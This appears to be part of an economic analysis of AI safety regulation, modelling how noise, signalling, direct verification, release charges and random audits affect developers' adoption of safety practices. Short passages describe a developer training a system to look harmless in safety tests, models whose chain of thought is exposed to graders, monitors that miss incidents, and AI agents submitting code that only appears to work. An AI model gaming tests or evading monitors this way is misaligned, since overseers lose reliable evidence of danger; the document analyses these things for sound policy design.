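With a standard deviation of 0.5, a developer at x = 1 fails half the time. Raising x by 0.01 would cost it about 0.01 but lower the chance of a penalty by 0.8 percentage points, reducing the expected penalty by 0.016. The developer keeps adding thoroughness until x is about 1.31, where a further increase would cost more than it saves. Moderate noise encourages this extra work because many reports fall close to the passing threshold, where slightly more thoroughness is often enough to turn a fail into a pass.

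With a standard deviation of 2, the same extra 0.01 lowers the chance of a penalty by only 0.2 percentage points and saves 0.004. The verdict depends mostly on luck, so the developer cuts its work to 0.38 and pays the penalty more often than not. This neglect reduces society's net benefit by about 0.19 from a possible 0.5, compared with a reduction of about 0.05 from the excess work at moderate noise.

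The standard reference for this result is Craswell and Calfee (1986), *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*. A working paper by the same two economists, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), models firms that must choose how careful to be before they know how much care a court will demand. A careless firm might escape liability, which weakens its reason to comply. But more care also lowers the chance of being liable at all, which pushes firms towards doing too much. Either effect can be the larger one, even when errors are equally likely in both directions. According to the paper, errors in measuring what a firm did have the same marginal effect as doubt about the standard, so the reasoning also applies to a noisy report. The paper also finds that firms that dislike risk lean further towards excess.

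The size of the penalty matters too. Calfee and Craswell calculate the right fixed fine by dividing the harm that a little more care would prevent by how much the extra care lowers the chance of punishment. In the example, this gives a fine of about 1.25 when the standard deviation is 0.5 and about 5 when it is 2. A regulator that doesn't know how noisy its reports are can't tell whether a fine of 2 is too high or too low.

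Legal scholars disagree about how often uncertainty leads firms to take too much care. Schwartz's review of the debate, *Legal Error* (1998), concludes that, on the assumptions of Craswell and Calfee, firms will generally do so unless courts' errors vary a great deal. Kahan and Grady argue that this result depends on making a negligent firm pay for all the harm. Kahan's example is a fence around a cricket ground. The efficient height is ten feet, but the court wrongly demands eleven. If the owner is liable only for balls that an eleven-foot fence would have stopped, the extra foot costs more to build than it saves in damages, so the owner builds ten feet and accepts the liability.

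A regulator could copy this by making the penalty proportional to the reported shortfall. With a charge of 1 per unit of shortfall and a standard deviation of 0.5, the developer in the example would choose about 0.72, so it would adopt too little instead of too much. But refusing to permit a system works like a fixed penalty, because a developer that misses the standard even slightly loses the whole release. Kahan and Grady's objection is therefore weak where the regulator's main power is to refuse permission.

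This kind of excess is also possible only when a developer chooses how much to do, rather than whether to do it at all. Schwartz explains that if a firm can only comply or not comply, errors in either direction make compliance less attractive, because a compliant firm might be punished anyway and a firm that breaks the rule might get away with it. This fits the release model, where the test's failure to catch every dangerous system only weakened the reason to adopt. Noise may make a developer test for too many hours, but it won't lead the developer to adopt a practice it would otherwise have skipped.

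How strongly firms respond to uncertainty is less clear. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that a firm might raise or lower its effort only slightly, and that uncertainty mainly raises its risk of the regulator's disapproval. They are not surprised that large companies will accept less favorable rules if the rules are clear. In the example, the developer facing moderate noise expects to pay 0.86 for its work and 0.53 in penalties, or 1.39 in total, so it would rather meet an exact requirement of 1.6 at a cost of 1.28. *Probabilistic Compliance* finds that less uncertainty tends to increase compliance, which is the opposite of what happens in the example when the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to zero.

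There may still be too little evidence to settle the matter. When Schwartz reviewed it, he found none showing which errors courts actually make or how firms respond to them, and he thought this greatly reduced the theory's practical value.

### Adopting a practice to stand out

A developer may also adopt a practice mainly because of what the regulator will infer about the developer. Economists call such an action a signal, and the classic analysis is Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, employers can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive the applicant will be. Education there doesn't make anyone more productive, but it is easier for productive people to get. Employers can therefore offer educated applicants higher pay and find that only productive people thought education worthwhile.

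Suppose two developers, one careful and one careless, look the same to the regulator. A visible practice, such as opening all safety tests to outside observers, would cost the careful developer 1 and the careless one 2, because the careless one would first have to put its records and systems in order. The regulator gives any developer that adopts the practice favourable treatment, worth 1.5 to that developer. The practice itself makes the public safer by an amount worth 0.5.

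The careful developer adopts and gains 0.5. The careless developer would lose 0.5 by adopting, so it doesn't, and the regulator correctly concludes that adopters are careful. But the careful developer has spent 1 to produce 0.5 of safety. If the regulator had already known which developer was careful, that developer would have had no reason to adopt.

The waste could be larger or smaller, depending on what the regulator expects. If it expected a smaller version of the practice, costing the careful developer 0.8 and the careless one 1.6, the careless developer would still not adopt it. If it expected a larger version, costing them 1.4 and 2.8, the careful developer still would. LSE's *Signaling and Screening* (2009), a lecture note on Spence's paper, states that there are infinitely many such outcomes. Nothing in the model leads the regulator to choose the cheapest one, and developers can't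 reach it on their own, because a careful developer that did less than the regulator expected would look careless.

This happens only if the regulator can see adoption, since both developers would claim to have adopted the practice if the regulator relied on their word. Direct verification can therefore create over-adoption that did not exist under reporting. A large prize or a noisy report can also cause over-adoption without verification.

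The main reply is that society benefits from being able to tell careful developers from careless ones. Suppose favourable treatment means faster permission to release, and giving it to the careless developer would cause expected harm of 3. Without the signal, a regulator that trusted both developers would expose the public to that harm. With the signal, the careless developer loses its faster release, which was worth 1.5 to it. Even if all of that counts as a loss to society, telling the two developers apart is worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. The careful developer's adoption also provides 0.5 of direct safety, so it is worth 2 to society and costs 1, which means it isn't over-adoption.

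The sorting would have no value if the regulator had no good use for it. If favourable treatment meant a place on a list of approved suppliers, and the careless developer would have done the work just as safely, the list would only move business from one company to the other. Society would then lose 0.5, as in the first version of the example. The signal is also wasteful if the regulator could learn the same thing using fewer resources, for instance from records it already holds.

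Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that developers and governments cut corners on safety partly because they fear that others are doing so, and that it is easier to be careful when you know that others are too. If so, a developer that credibly showed it was careful would also make its rivals safer, which would raise the efficient cutoff further. Brundage also thinks such signals are hard to produce, since the information that would convince outsiders may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property.

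### Costly signals from AI companies

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals in AI by when the sender bears the cost. A developer can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can spend money at the start, for example on testing facilities, or commit to expenses that continue for years, such as regular verification. It can also spend money that it may later earn back, for example on research that makes models easier to interpret. A practice in this last group is less likely to be excessive, because it benefits the developer beyond the impression it makes.

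Several actions by AI companies fit the idea. OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a document about a model's risks and tests, and Anthropic delayed releasing its chatbot Claude. In April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for broad release and gave access only to selected technology partners, so that they could strengthen their defences first.

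Holding back a model can be read as a precaution against attacks, but a commentary from Fudan University describes Anthropic's decision as part of a longer effort to build a story about AI safety that strengthens its market position. Both accounts could be true, since a precaution that wins customers may also prevent attacks. Neither is enough to judge whether Anthropic adopted too much. That depends on whether it would have held the model back if nobody had been watching, and whether the attacks avoided were worth the benefits that the public went without.

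Withholding a model may not separate careful developers from careless ones. Spence's argument works only if the signal costs careful developers less than careless ones. The cost here is mostly lost revenue, which a careless company with other products to sell may bear more easily than a careful company with none. The public would then learn more about the company's finances than about how careful it is.

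The sacrifice a signal requires can also change after a company has sent it. Anthropic had set limits on military use of its models, which the Fudan University commentary describes as a way of cultivating a reputation for responsibility. In June 2026, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a national security directive required American agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A company that keeps such limits now risks losing government contracts, which makes its commitment easier to believe, but the limits don't prevent any more harm than before.

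### Practices aimed at the report

Some measures improve a developer's report more than they improve its system. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) includes among the challenges for signalling by AI companies that a company may be able to send a signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate, and that perverse incentives can change what the signal means.

In the release model, a developer that has adopted the safety practice can still do a lot of damage by also training its system to look harmless in the test. Suppose ten in every 100 such systems are dangerous, and this training reduces the number the test catches from five to one. Then 99 systems get clean reports instead of 95, and nine of the 99 are dangerous. That is 9.1%, just under the regulator's limit of 10%, so the regulator keeps permitting systems with clean reports even if it knows what the developer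 has done.

The training raises the developer's chance of release by four percentage points, so the developer will pay up to 0.04V for it. Society loses 0.36W, because each dangerous system that is released does 10W of harm and only W of good. The efficient cutoff for this measure is below zero, so any spending on it is too much.

Training for the test also makes a developer less likely to adopt the real safety practice. A developer that skips the practice and trains for the test gets a clean report 97% of the time, compared with 95% for an honest adopter. Once it has trained for the test, the safety practice adds only two percentage points to its chance of release, so its adoption cutoff for that practice falls from 0.10V to 0.02V. If many developers skipped the practice and trained for the test, the regulator would be right to stop trusting clean reports.

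A regulator that judged models by how innocent their reasoning looked would similarly tempt developers to deliberately let graders read the chain of thought.

Other measures do some good but are a poor use of money. For example, a filter that blocks the specific questions in a standard test will stop a few real attackers, and a longer safety document may help a careful reader. A developer that chooses measures by how much they improve its report will buy too many of this kind, and may neglect less visible ones that would have prevented more harm.

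### How much evidence is there?

There is little evidence that AI developers over-adopt safety practices. To show that they do, someone would have to compare the resources a practice uses with the harm it prevented and the value of what others learned from it, and the prevented harm is very hard to observe. For example, there is an estimate of how much computing power OpenAI's monitoring uses, but whether that is too much depends on how many serious incidents the monitoring stops and how bad they would have been.

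The studies of share prices and model usage are evidence about how much developers stand to gain from a release, not about what they do to get it. The Anthropic cases show that a company will make visible sacrifices, but withholding a model that could have helped criminals break into computer systems may have been well worth it. Redwood Research's advice not to focus too much on graders and the chain of thought is a warning about what could happen.

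It is easier to point to developers adopting too few safety practices than too many. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both accidentally exposed their models' chain of thought to graders, a mistake that Redwood's researchers thought would have taken little effort to prevent.

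## What does direct verification change, and does it bring adoption to the right level?

If the regulator can check whether a developer adopted a safety practice, a careless developer can no longer pass for a careful one by sending a clean report. In the release model, verification makes developers far more willing to adopt the practice. It can make them too willing, because permission to release may be worth more to the developer than the practice is worth to society.

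### When permission depends on the practice

In the earlier case, release is worth as much to the developer as to society (V = W), and a dangerous system does harm worth 10W. After a clean report, the chance of danger is 5.3% with the practice and 17.6% without it, and the regulator's limit is 10%. If the regulator can see whether a developer has adopted the practice, at no cost and without error, it permits adopters with clean reports and refuses everyone else.

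Under direct verification, a developer has a 95% chance of release if it adopts the practice and none if it skips it, so the adoption cutoff rises from 0.10V to 0.95V. If W is $100 million and the practice costs $30 million, the developer adopts it and expects a profit of $65 million, while society gains $15 million. Under reporting, both got nothing. Brundage and colleagues make a similar case for auditing, warning that without it, responsible developers bear higher safety costs while less cautious ones make similar claims more cheaply.

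Direct verification also removes the outcome in which the regulator trusts nobody. The regulator can now distinguish a lone adopter from the companies that haven't adopted, so a careful company no longer depends on 59% of the industry being careful too.

Verification is also valuable where trust already exists. In the earlier example with 100 developers, the 30 with high costs skipped the practice and released their systems anyway, at an expected cost to society of $65 million each. With verification, those 30 adopt the practice, and each brings a gain of $15 million. The total improvement is $2.4 billion, or $24 million averaged over all 100 developers, before subtracting the cost of the checks.

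The regulator still needs the test report. Even with the practice, 10% of systems are dangerous, and releasing systems untested brings society no net gain. The regulator refuses release if there is a test but no practice, so the gain of 0.45W requires both.

Checking the safety practice does not stop a developer from also training its system to look harmless in the test, unless the inspectors look for that training too.

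### Why verification can overshoot

The efficient cutoff is still 0.45W, so verification moves the adoption cutoff from less than a quarter of the right level to more than twice the right level. Suppose the practice costs $60 million. The developer adopts it and expects a profit of $35 million, but other people bear an expected $50 million of harm from the systems that are dangerous despite the practice and the clean report, so society has a net loss of $15 million. The developer ignores that harm because permission gives it the full value of release.

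How much excessive adoption matters depends on what the practice costs. Suppose developers' costs range evenly from zero to $100 million. Under reporting, too few would adopt for the regulator to trust clean reports, so it refuses everyone and society gains nothing. Under verification alone, society loses an average of $2.4 million per developer, because so many adopt at costs above $45 million. If only those with costs below $45 million adopted, society would gain an average of $10 million. But if costs range from zero to $50 million, verification alone brings an average gain of $20 million, and preventing the few excessive adoptions would add only about $0.25 million.

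Keeping graders away from the chain of thought costs far less than 45% of the value of a release, so overshooting is unlikely to be a problem for that practice alone. It could become a problem if the regulator made permission depend on a long list of practices. The developer would then adopt the whole list if it cost less than 0.95V, even if some items added little safety.

Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, find a similar excess in a different setting. In their model, a firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it might do. More investigation makes the product less likely to succeed. If the regulator bans products whose harm is unknown and does not investigate them itself, the firm can earn money only by producing evidence, so it investigates more than is good for society.

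Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of success is proportional to the resources spent on development. A firm facing a ban would then devote half its resources to investigation, since it earns nothing without evidence. But if the regulator could investigate after release, a product of unknown harm might still be worth, say, 40% as much to society as one whose harm the firm had revealed. In that case the firm should spend only a sixth of its resources on investigation, though the ban gives it no reason to spend less than half.

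### A charge for the remaining harm

The regulator can correct the overshoot in the release model by charging developers when they release a system. The charge should equal the expected harm that remains after adoption and a clean report, which is 5.3% of 10W, or about 0.53W. The developer then keeps 0.47W from a release, and a 95% chance of that is worth 0.45W, which makes its adoption cutoff equal to the efficient cutoff.

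With W at $100 million, the charge is about $53 million. A developer whose practice costs $60 million no longer adopts it, while one whose practice costs $30 million still does and expects to keep $15 million.

Without verification, the same charge would discourage adoption. Adopters and non-adopters with clean reports would both pay it, so a ten-percentage-point higher chance of release would be worth only about 0.05V. That is half the original adoption cutoff, which was already too low.

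Liability for actual harm could also produce the right cutoff, but when a release is worth $100 million, a charge of $53 million is easier to collect than damages of $350 million. The charge could take the form of compulsory insurance, with a lower premium for verified practices. However, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) note in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies.

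The right charge depends on how much of the value of release the developer captures. In general, it equals the remaining expected harm plus V − W. If customers keep half of the benefit, V is 0.5W, and verification alone gives a cutoff of 0.475W, which is nearly right. The right charge is then about 0.03W. If the regulator instead charged for the full remaining harm, 0.53W, it would stop every release, because the charge would exceed what the developer could earn.

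### Developers that underestimate the risk

The analysis so far assumes that the developer and the regulator agree about how dangerous the system is likely to be. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, they may disagree, and only the developer knows its own belief about the risk. The developer can release an AI system to everyone at once or try it on a limited group first. The trial may reveal how much harm the system does to people outside the transaction, and the developer can then expand the release or withdraw the system.

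Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are at least as optimistic about this harm as society is. A tax equal to the harm that actually occurs therefore fails, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too widely. A tax based on expected harm could work if the regulator adjusted it to the developer's beliefs. But the regulator would have to ask developers what they believe, and they would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are to pay less.

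The proposed solution is for the regulator to cap the number of users in a trial if the risk is uncertain enough. After seeing the results, the regulator permits full release or orders withdrawal. This achieves the best outcome for society, judged by society's beliefs, even though the regulator never learns what the developer believes.

The best size for the trial depends on the ratio between the expected benefit of what people learn from it and the expected harm of running it. As an invented example, suppose the chance of learning about the risk rises with the square root of the share of the population in the trial, and reaches 100% only when everyone takes part. If society puts the ratio at 0.4, the best trial covers 4% of the population. A developer that puts it at 1.2, because it is optimistic and ignores harm to others, would choose 36%. If the regulator caps the trial at 4%, every developer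 goes up to the cap, because every developer wants a larger trial than society does.

Verification has a similar advantage in the release model. A developer convinced that its system is safe with or without the practice expects to pass the test and never to cause harm, so neither a test nor the threat of liability gives it a reason to adopt. But if it can get permission to release only by adopting, and must pay 0.53W on release, it will spend up to 0.47W on the practice, which is close to the efficient 0.45W.

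The two problems differ because, in the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, everyone sees the results of the trial, and the main uncertainty is about something neither side knows yet. If the developer could run a careless trial or hide a bad result, the problem of hidden action would return, and the regulator would have to check how the developer ran the trial.

Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two largely agree about the risk, and courts can enforce damages. Their case for testing and approval is stronger when developers can't pay for large harms. They describe Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos as the kind of limited trial their model predicts.

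### When the regulator would permit the system anyway

Seeing adoption helps only if the regulator responds to it. Suppose a dangerous system does harm worth 5W instead of 10W. The regulator will now permit a system if the chance that it is dangerous is 20% or less. That includes a non-adopter's system with a clean report, which has a 17.6% chance of being dangerous. The developer's chance of release is again 95% with the practice and 85% without it, so its adoption cutoff is 0.10V whether or not the regulator can see adoption.

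The efficient cutoff is higher than before. With the practice, society expects to gain 0.95W and lose 0.25W, which leaves 0.70W. Without it, society expects to gain 0.85W and lose 0.75W, which leaves 0.10W. The practice is worth the difference, 0.60W. It is worth more than before, even though a dangerous system does half as much harm, because a refusal no longer prevents the harm from non-adopters' systems.

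The regulator could announce that it will refuse non-adopters anyway. But once a developer has skipped the practice and produced a clean report, refusing permission would leave society worse off by an expected 0.12W, so the developer may guess that the regulator will relent. If the developer believes the threat, its cutoff rises to 0.95V, which is too high.

A fine is a better penalty because it takes money from the developer without withholding a useful system from everyone else. A fine of 0.5W for non-adoption equals the expected harm that the practice would have prevented. Added to the developer's existing gain of 0.10V, it brings the adoption cutoff to 0.60W. The regulator has to commit to the fine before the developer decides whether to adopt the practice, since a fine introduced afterwards can't change that decision.

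The regulator may also have to commit to the checks. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) explains why in a more general model of regulation. If a regulator expects every report to be truthful, it has no reason to pay for an audit afterwards, so its commitment to audit has to be enforceable. Similarly, a regulator that expects every developer to adopt the practice would be tempted to skip the checks to save their cost, and developers that foresaw this could stop adopting it.

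Many practices may be like this, because a developer that has done enough to win permission gains little by doing more. Suppose that, in the original model, a second practice would cut the danger from 10% to 9%. It would be worth 0.055W, or $5.5 million, to society, but it would raise the chance of release by only half a percentage point, so the developer would pay at most $0.5 million for it even if the regulator could see everything. The release charge can correct this too, if it depends on which practices inspectors have verified. Lowering the charge from $52.6 million to $47.1 million for developers that adopt both practices would make the second one worth the full $5.5 million to them.

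Keeping graders away from the chain of thought may be a practice of this kind. A regulator that discovered graders had seen it in a few training runs would probably not withdraw a released model for that reason alone, especially if tests showed no clear loss of monitorability. Bad publicity might penalise the developer instead. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that disclosing several indicators of monitorability would give developers a reputational reason to preserve it. But today's disclosures rest largely on developers' own evaluations, so the paper also recommends an audit across developers by embedded evaluators or an independent organisation with deeper access.

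Customers can be in the same position as a regulator that would permit the system anyway. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a company that uses an AI system monitors it less if switching to another supplier is expensive. Evidence of poor safety is less useful to a customer that can't credibly threaten to leave.

### When most of the prize comes from rivals

Verification makes over-adoption worse if the developer gains far more from release than society does. Suppose again that a dangerous system does harm worth 10W, but release is worth 8W to the developer because it takes 7W from rivals. The adoption cutoff was 0.80W under reporting, already above the efficient 0.45W, and it rises to 7.6W under verification. If W is $100 million, the developer would spend up to $760 million on a practice worth $45 million to society.

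Charging only for the remaining harm would lower the cutoff to 7.1W. The regulator must also take away the 7W that the developer gains at its rivals' expense, which makes the total charge 7.53W. The developer then keeps 0.47W from each release, as before, and its cutoff returns to 0.45W.

Such a charge would be hard to set. If the regulator thought release was worth 7W to the developer, it would charge 6.53W, and the cutoff would be 1.4W, about three times the efficient level. If it thought release was worth 9W, it would charge 8.53W, and the developer would not release at all. To set the charge correctly, the regulator would need to know how many of the new system's customers would otherwise have bought from a rival, which is difficult to estimate even after a release.

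Over-adoption also begins at a much smaller prize under verification. V has to exceed only 0.47W, compared with 4.5W under reporting. V can easily be that large even if the developer takes no business from its rivals.

Competition can also raise spending on safety without any regulator. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The model's mistakes cost the firms money, and each firm can reduce those costs by paying for more safety training. Lower costs also help a firm win business from the others, so the firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits.

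That does not necessarily mean they invest more than is good for society, since combined profits leave out benefits to customers and other people. Tsoy's model also covers only relatively minor errors, not catastrophic risks. The provider of the language model may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates with the firms don't give it the full value of its safety work.

Firms may spend too much on checking their own AI agents. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests, so that an agent gets less credit for code that only appears to work. The paper finds that owners do not necessarily buy too little verification, and that a small coordinated cut in it would raise welfare if the agents posed no common risk. When there is a common risk, verification also makes losses less likely.

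### Which company should the regulator check?

Often one company develops a general AI model and another adapts it for a particular use, so they share responsibility for the product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a safety requirement on only the company that adapts the model can make the product less safe. The paper assumes that strict penalties make companies comply, so this result does not depend on cheating.

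A simple version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue of 2, which the two companies share equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product's safety is 1 and each company earns 0.75.

Now the regulator requires the adapting company to bring the finished product's safety to at least 0.8. The developer can add no safety and leave the adapting company to supply the whole 0.8. The adapting company still earns 0.16, so it still takes part. The requirement therefore raises the developer's profit from 0.75 to 0.8 and lowers the product's safety from 1 to 0.8.

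This can happen when the requirement is weak, which Fast Company Middle East explains means a minimum no higher than the level the companies would have reached without regulation. Requirements on both companies can do better. If the developer must add at least 0.6 and the finished product must reach 1.2, each company adds 0.6 and earns 0.84. Both gain because each had been doing too little when it received only half the revenue from its own efforts.

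Tsoy does not find this backfiring effect. In Tsoy's analysis, a minimum safety level increases investment whether it applies to the provider or to the firms that use its AI model, although a strict minimum reduces profits and might drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to simplifications by Laufer and colleagues, who use a stylised cost function and do not directly model competition among the firms that adapt the AI model. Backfiring is therefore a possibility to guard against when setting requirements, but it is not a general prediction.

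Both models assume compliance with the minimum, so they do not show whether a regulator needs direct verification to achieve it. They do show why it matters what the regulator verifies. If inspectors check only the hospital that uses an AI system, the company that built the underlying model may cut back on safety practices that the hospital can't fully replace.

A regulator takes a similar risk when it measures a convenient substitute for what matters. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) studies when a regulator with limited evidence can keep out non-compliant providers without also excluding compliant ones. It warns that even a rule that does this could give false legitimacy to a weak standard if the regulator measures the wrong thing.

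### Making it safe to find problems

For discovery practices, verification mainly helps the regulator interpret bad news. In the earlier example, monitoring raised the share of incidents that the developer noticed from 20% to 80%, and each report cost the developer $10 million. The adoption cutoff was minus $0.6 million, compared with an efficient cutoff of $0.9 million.

Figueroa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about investigating a product's harm before release. If the regulator permits products whose harm is unknown, evidence of harm only brings fines, so the firm does not investigate.

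Seeing that a developer monitors its system does not help if the regulator still counts every report against the developer. But the regulator can now adjust for how closely the developer monitors. In the earlier comparison, the careful developer looked twice as dangerous as the careless one because it had a 4% chance of reporting an incident each year, against 2%. If the regulator knows that the careful developer catches 80% of incidents and the careless one 20%, it can calculate that their true incident rates are 5% and 10% a year.

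Information about coverage would make a large difference to real reports. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two reported cases, and Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. If problems occur evenly across a run, a monitor that covers a fifth of the samples will miss about four problems for every one it can find. *Deviant Machines* contrasts these company disclosures with a report by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, which includes the denominator needed to turn a count of incidents into a rate.

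The correction is less useful for rare events. A developer with a 4% chance of reporting an incident each year would file one report every 25 years on average, so a regulator could not estimate that developer's incident rate from a year or two of reports. The regulator would have to combine records from many developers or look at more frequent, less serious incidents.

A regulator that can verify coverage can also adjust the penalty. If it reduces the cost of a report from $10 million to $2.5 million for developers with verified monitoring, the expected penalty is $0.2 million a year whether or not the developer monitors, so finding more incidents no longer costs it extra. Unlike full immunity, this preserves some reason to prevent incidents, since halving the incident rate still saves the developer $0.1 million a year.

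The adoption cutoff is now zero, so the developer still won't pay $0.2 million for monitoring. The regulator can raise the cutoff to the efficient $0.9 million by charging developers without verified monitoring that amount each year. It could also pay developers that have verified monitoring.

In practice, the regulator controls only part of what a report costs the developer. Suppose $4 million of the $10 million comes from lost customers and the rest from the regulator's penalties. Even if the regulator reduces its share to $1.5 million for developers with verified monitors, monitoring still raises the developer's expected losses by $0.24 million. The annual charge would then have to be about $1.1 million. Inspectors would also need to check that the developer reports what its monitors find, because a developer could monitor well and still withhold the results.

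The table lists these cases alongside the earlier examples of noisy measurement and of developers that adopt a practice to stand out. As before, the figures are illustrative, and we assume the checks are free and exact.

| Cause of the error | Adoption under reporting | Effect of verification alone | What the regulator must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test misses dangerous systems | Too little: cutoff of 0.10W, efficient cutoff of 0.45W | Too much: cutoff rises to 0.95W | A charge of 0.53W on release |
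| The regulator expects nobody to adopt | None, even if the practice is cheap | Removes this outcome | Nothing for this error, though adoption can still overshoot |
| The regulator would permit non-adopters anyway | Too little: cutoff of 0.10W, efficient cutoff of 0.60W | No change | A fine of 0.5W for non-adoption, with a commitment to impose it |
| The developer takes most of its prize from rivals | Too much: cutoff of 0.80W, efficient cutoff of 0.45W | Far too much: cutoff rises to 7.6W | A charge of 7.53W on release |
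| Reports count against developers that look for problems | Too little: cutoff of −$0.6 million, efficient cutoff of $0.9 million | No change while each report costs the same | A lower penalty per report for verified monitors and a $0.9 million annual charge for lacking monitoring |
| The regulator measures thoroughness imprecisely | Too much with moderate noise, too little with heavy noise | Right level, if the regulator requires the efficient amount | Nothing |
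| Developers adopt a practice to stand out | No excess, because anyone can claim adoption | Can create too much adoption | Accept the cheapest version that careless developers would not copy |

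## How much checking is needed, and how far can reports replace it?

Real audits take skilled people, time and access to confidential records, so the assumption of free and exact checks on every developer is a useful simplification. A regulator can use fewer resources by auditing some developers at random. If developers can't tell who will be audited, even a small chance of an audit can make adopting the safety practice worthwhile, as long as a developer loses enough when an audit exposes a false claim.

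### Auditing some claims at random

In the release model, suppose every developer must report whether it has adopted the practice. The regulator refuses to release the systems of developers that admit they haven't. It audits each of the others with probability m, the *audit rate*, before deciding on release, and an audit shows without error whether the practice is in place. If an audit shows that a developer lied, the regulator refuses to release its system and fines it F, regardless of the test report.

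An adopter still expects 0.95V minus the cost of the practice. A developer that lies escapes the audit with probability 1 − m and then has an 85% chance of release. With probability m it pays F and releases nothing. Its expected profit is therefore 0.85V(1 − m) − mF, and it does better to adopt if the practice costs at most

0.10V + m(0.85V + F).

The 0.10V is the cutoff under reporting alone. The rest is the audit rate times what a developer loses when caught lying: its 85% chance of release plus the fine.

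Suppose release is worth V = $100 million to the developer and the practice costs $40 million, or 0.4V. Audits must then add 0.30V to the incentive. Without a fine, the required audit rate is 0.30/0.85, or about 35%. With a fine of 2V ($200 million), it is 0.30/2.85, or about 11%. If each audit costs $2 million, the fine reduces the regulator's average bill from $0.7 million to $0.2 million per developer.

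An audit rate that leads this developer to adopt its practice will be too low for one whose practice costs $60 million. With the rate at 11% and the fine at 2V, the second developer expects $55 million from lying and $35 million from adopting. To make lying worthless to every developer, the regulator must raise the rate to 0.85V/(0.85V + F), which is 30% with a fine of 2V. Without a fine, it would have to audit every claim.

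Once lying is worthless, a developer that doesn't adopt gets nothing, so the adoption cutoff rises to 0.95V, as it did when verification was certain. The release charge of 0.53W brings the cutoff back to the efficient 0.45W. A successful liar also has to pay the charge on release, which makes lying less attractive and lowers the audit rate needed to make it worthless from 30% to 17%. In this model, auditing 17 developers in 100 leads to the same adoption decisions as checking all of them, as long as the regulator can collect both the charge and the fine.

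Few companies build frontier systems, so a regulator that audited 11% of them each year could go a year without any audits. It could apply the rate to training runs instead. If five developers each did 20 runs a year and made one claim per run, the regulator would audit about 11 of the 100 claims.

### Audits that make mistakes

If an audit detects only half of the developers that lack the practice, a developer that lies is half as likely to be caught, so the regulator must audit twice as often to deter it. Without a fine, an audit that detected fewer than 35% of violations would not deter the developer with a cost of 0.4V, even if the regulator audited every claim.

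Audits can also wrongly find that an adopter lacks the practice. This weakens the reward for adopting, since an adopter may lose its release and pay the fine anyway. If an audit detects a share d of non-adopters and wrongly accuses a share w of adopters, the adoption cutoff becomes

0.10V + m[d(0.85V + F) − w(0.95V + F)].

The table gives the audit rate that a developer with a cost of 0.4V requires.

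| Quality of the audit | No fine | Fine of 2V |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 35% | 11% |
| Misses half of non-adopters | 71% | 21% |
| Misses half of non-adopters and wrongly accuses 10% of adopters | 91% | 27% |

In the last case, with a fine of 2V, an adopter can expect to lose about 8% of V to wrongful findings. A heavier fine would allow the regulator to audit less often, but it would barely reduce this loss, because each wrongful finding would cost the adopter more. If audits produced findings against adopters and non-adopters equally often, they would slightly discourage adoption, because adopters have a better chance of release and so more to lose.

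An honest lapse affects incentives much as a wrongful finding does. An accurate audit of the OpenAI training runs that accidentally exposed the chain of thought would have found that the company wasn't following the practice, although it had tried to. A fine would give developers a reason to check their own work, but it would also make a sincere attempt less worthwhile.

For some duties, the evidence is statistical and errors are unavoidable. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models audits of machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular people's data from a trained model. Thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate, so its operator is tempted to do too little. The auditor cannot observe how thorough the operator was, so it runs several tests, each of which sometimes misses a violation, and declares a violation if the operator fails any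 of them.

Repeating a test this way catches more violations but also accuses more innocent operators. In the release example, if two independent audits each caught half of non-adopters and wrongly accused 10% of adopters, together they would catch 75% of non-adopters and wrongly accuse 19% of adopters. With a fine of 2V, the regulator would have to visit 19% of developers instead of 27%. But it would carry out up to 38 audits per 100 developers instead of 27, so auditing more developers once each would be cheaper. Lin and colleagues also caution that tests of the same model may share their errors, which would make repetition even less useful.

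A developer may not know how good the auditors are. *Audits as Signals* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a situation in which some agencies always discover the truth when they audit and others never do, and the people who report to them can't tell which kind they face. A developer that thought there was an even chance of facing a competent auditor would act as if audits missed half of all violations. Competent agencies may therefore spend money to prove their ability, and incompetent ones may imitate them. The American tax authority, for example, publicises fraud cases just before the April filing deadline. A new AI regulator might have to audit more often than an established one until it had a record of exposing false claims.

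### If everyone adopts, why pay for audits?

Audits deter false claims only if developers believe the audits will happen. But a regulator that expects every developer to adopt the practice is tempted to save money by skipping the audits, which cost 0.02W, or $2 million, each. If developers foresee this, those for whom the practice costs more than 0.10V will no longer adopt it. Economists call this an inspection game.

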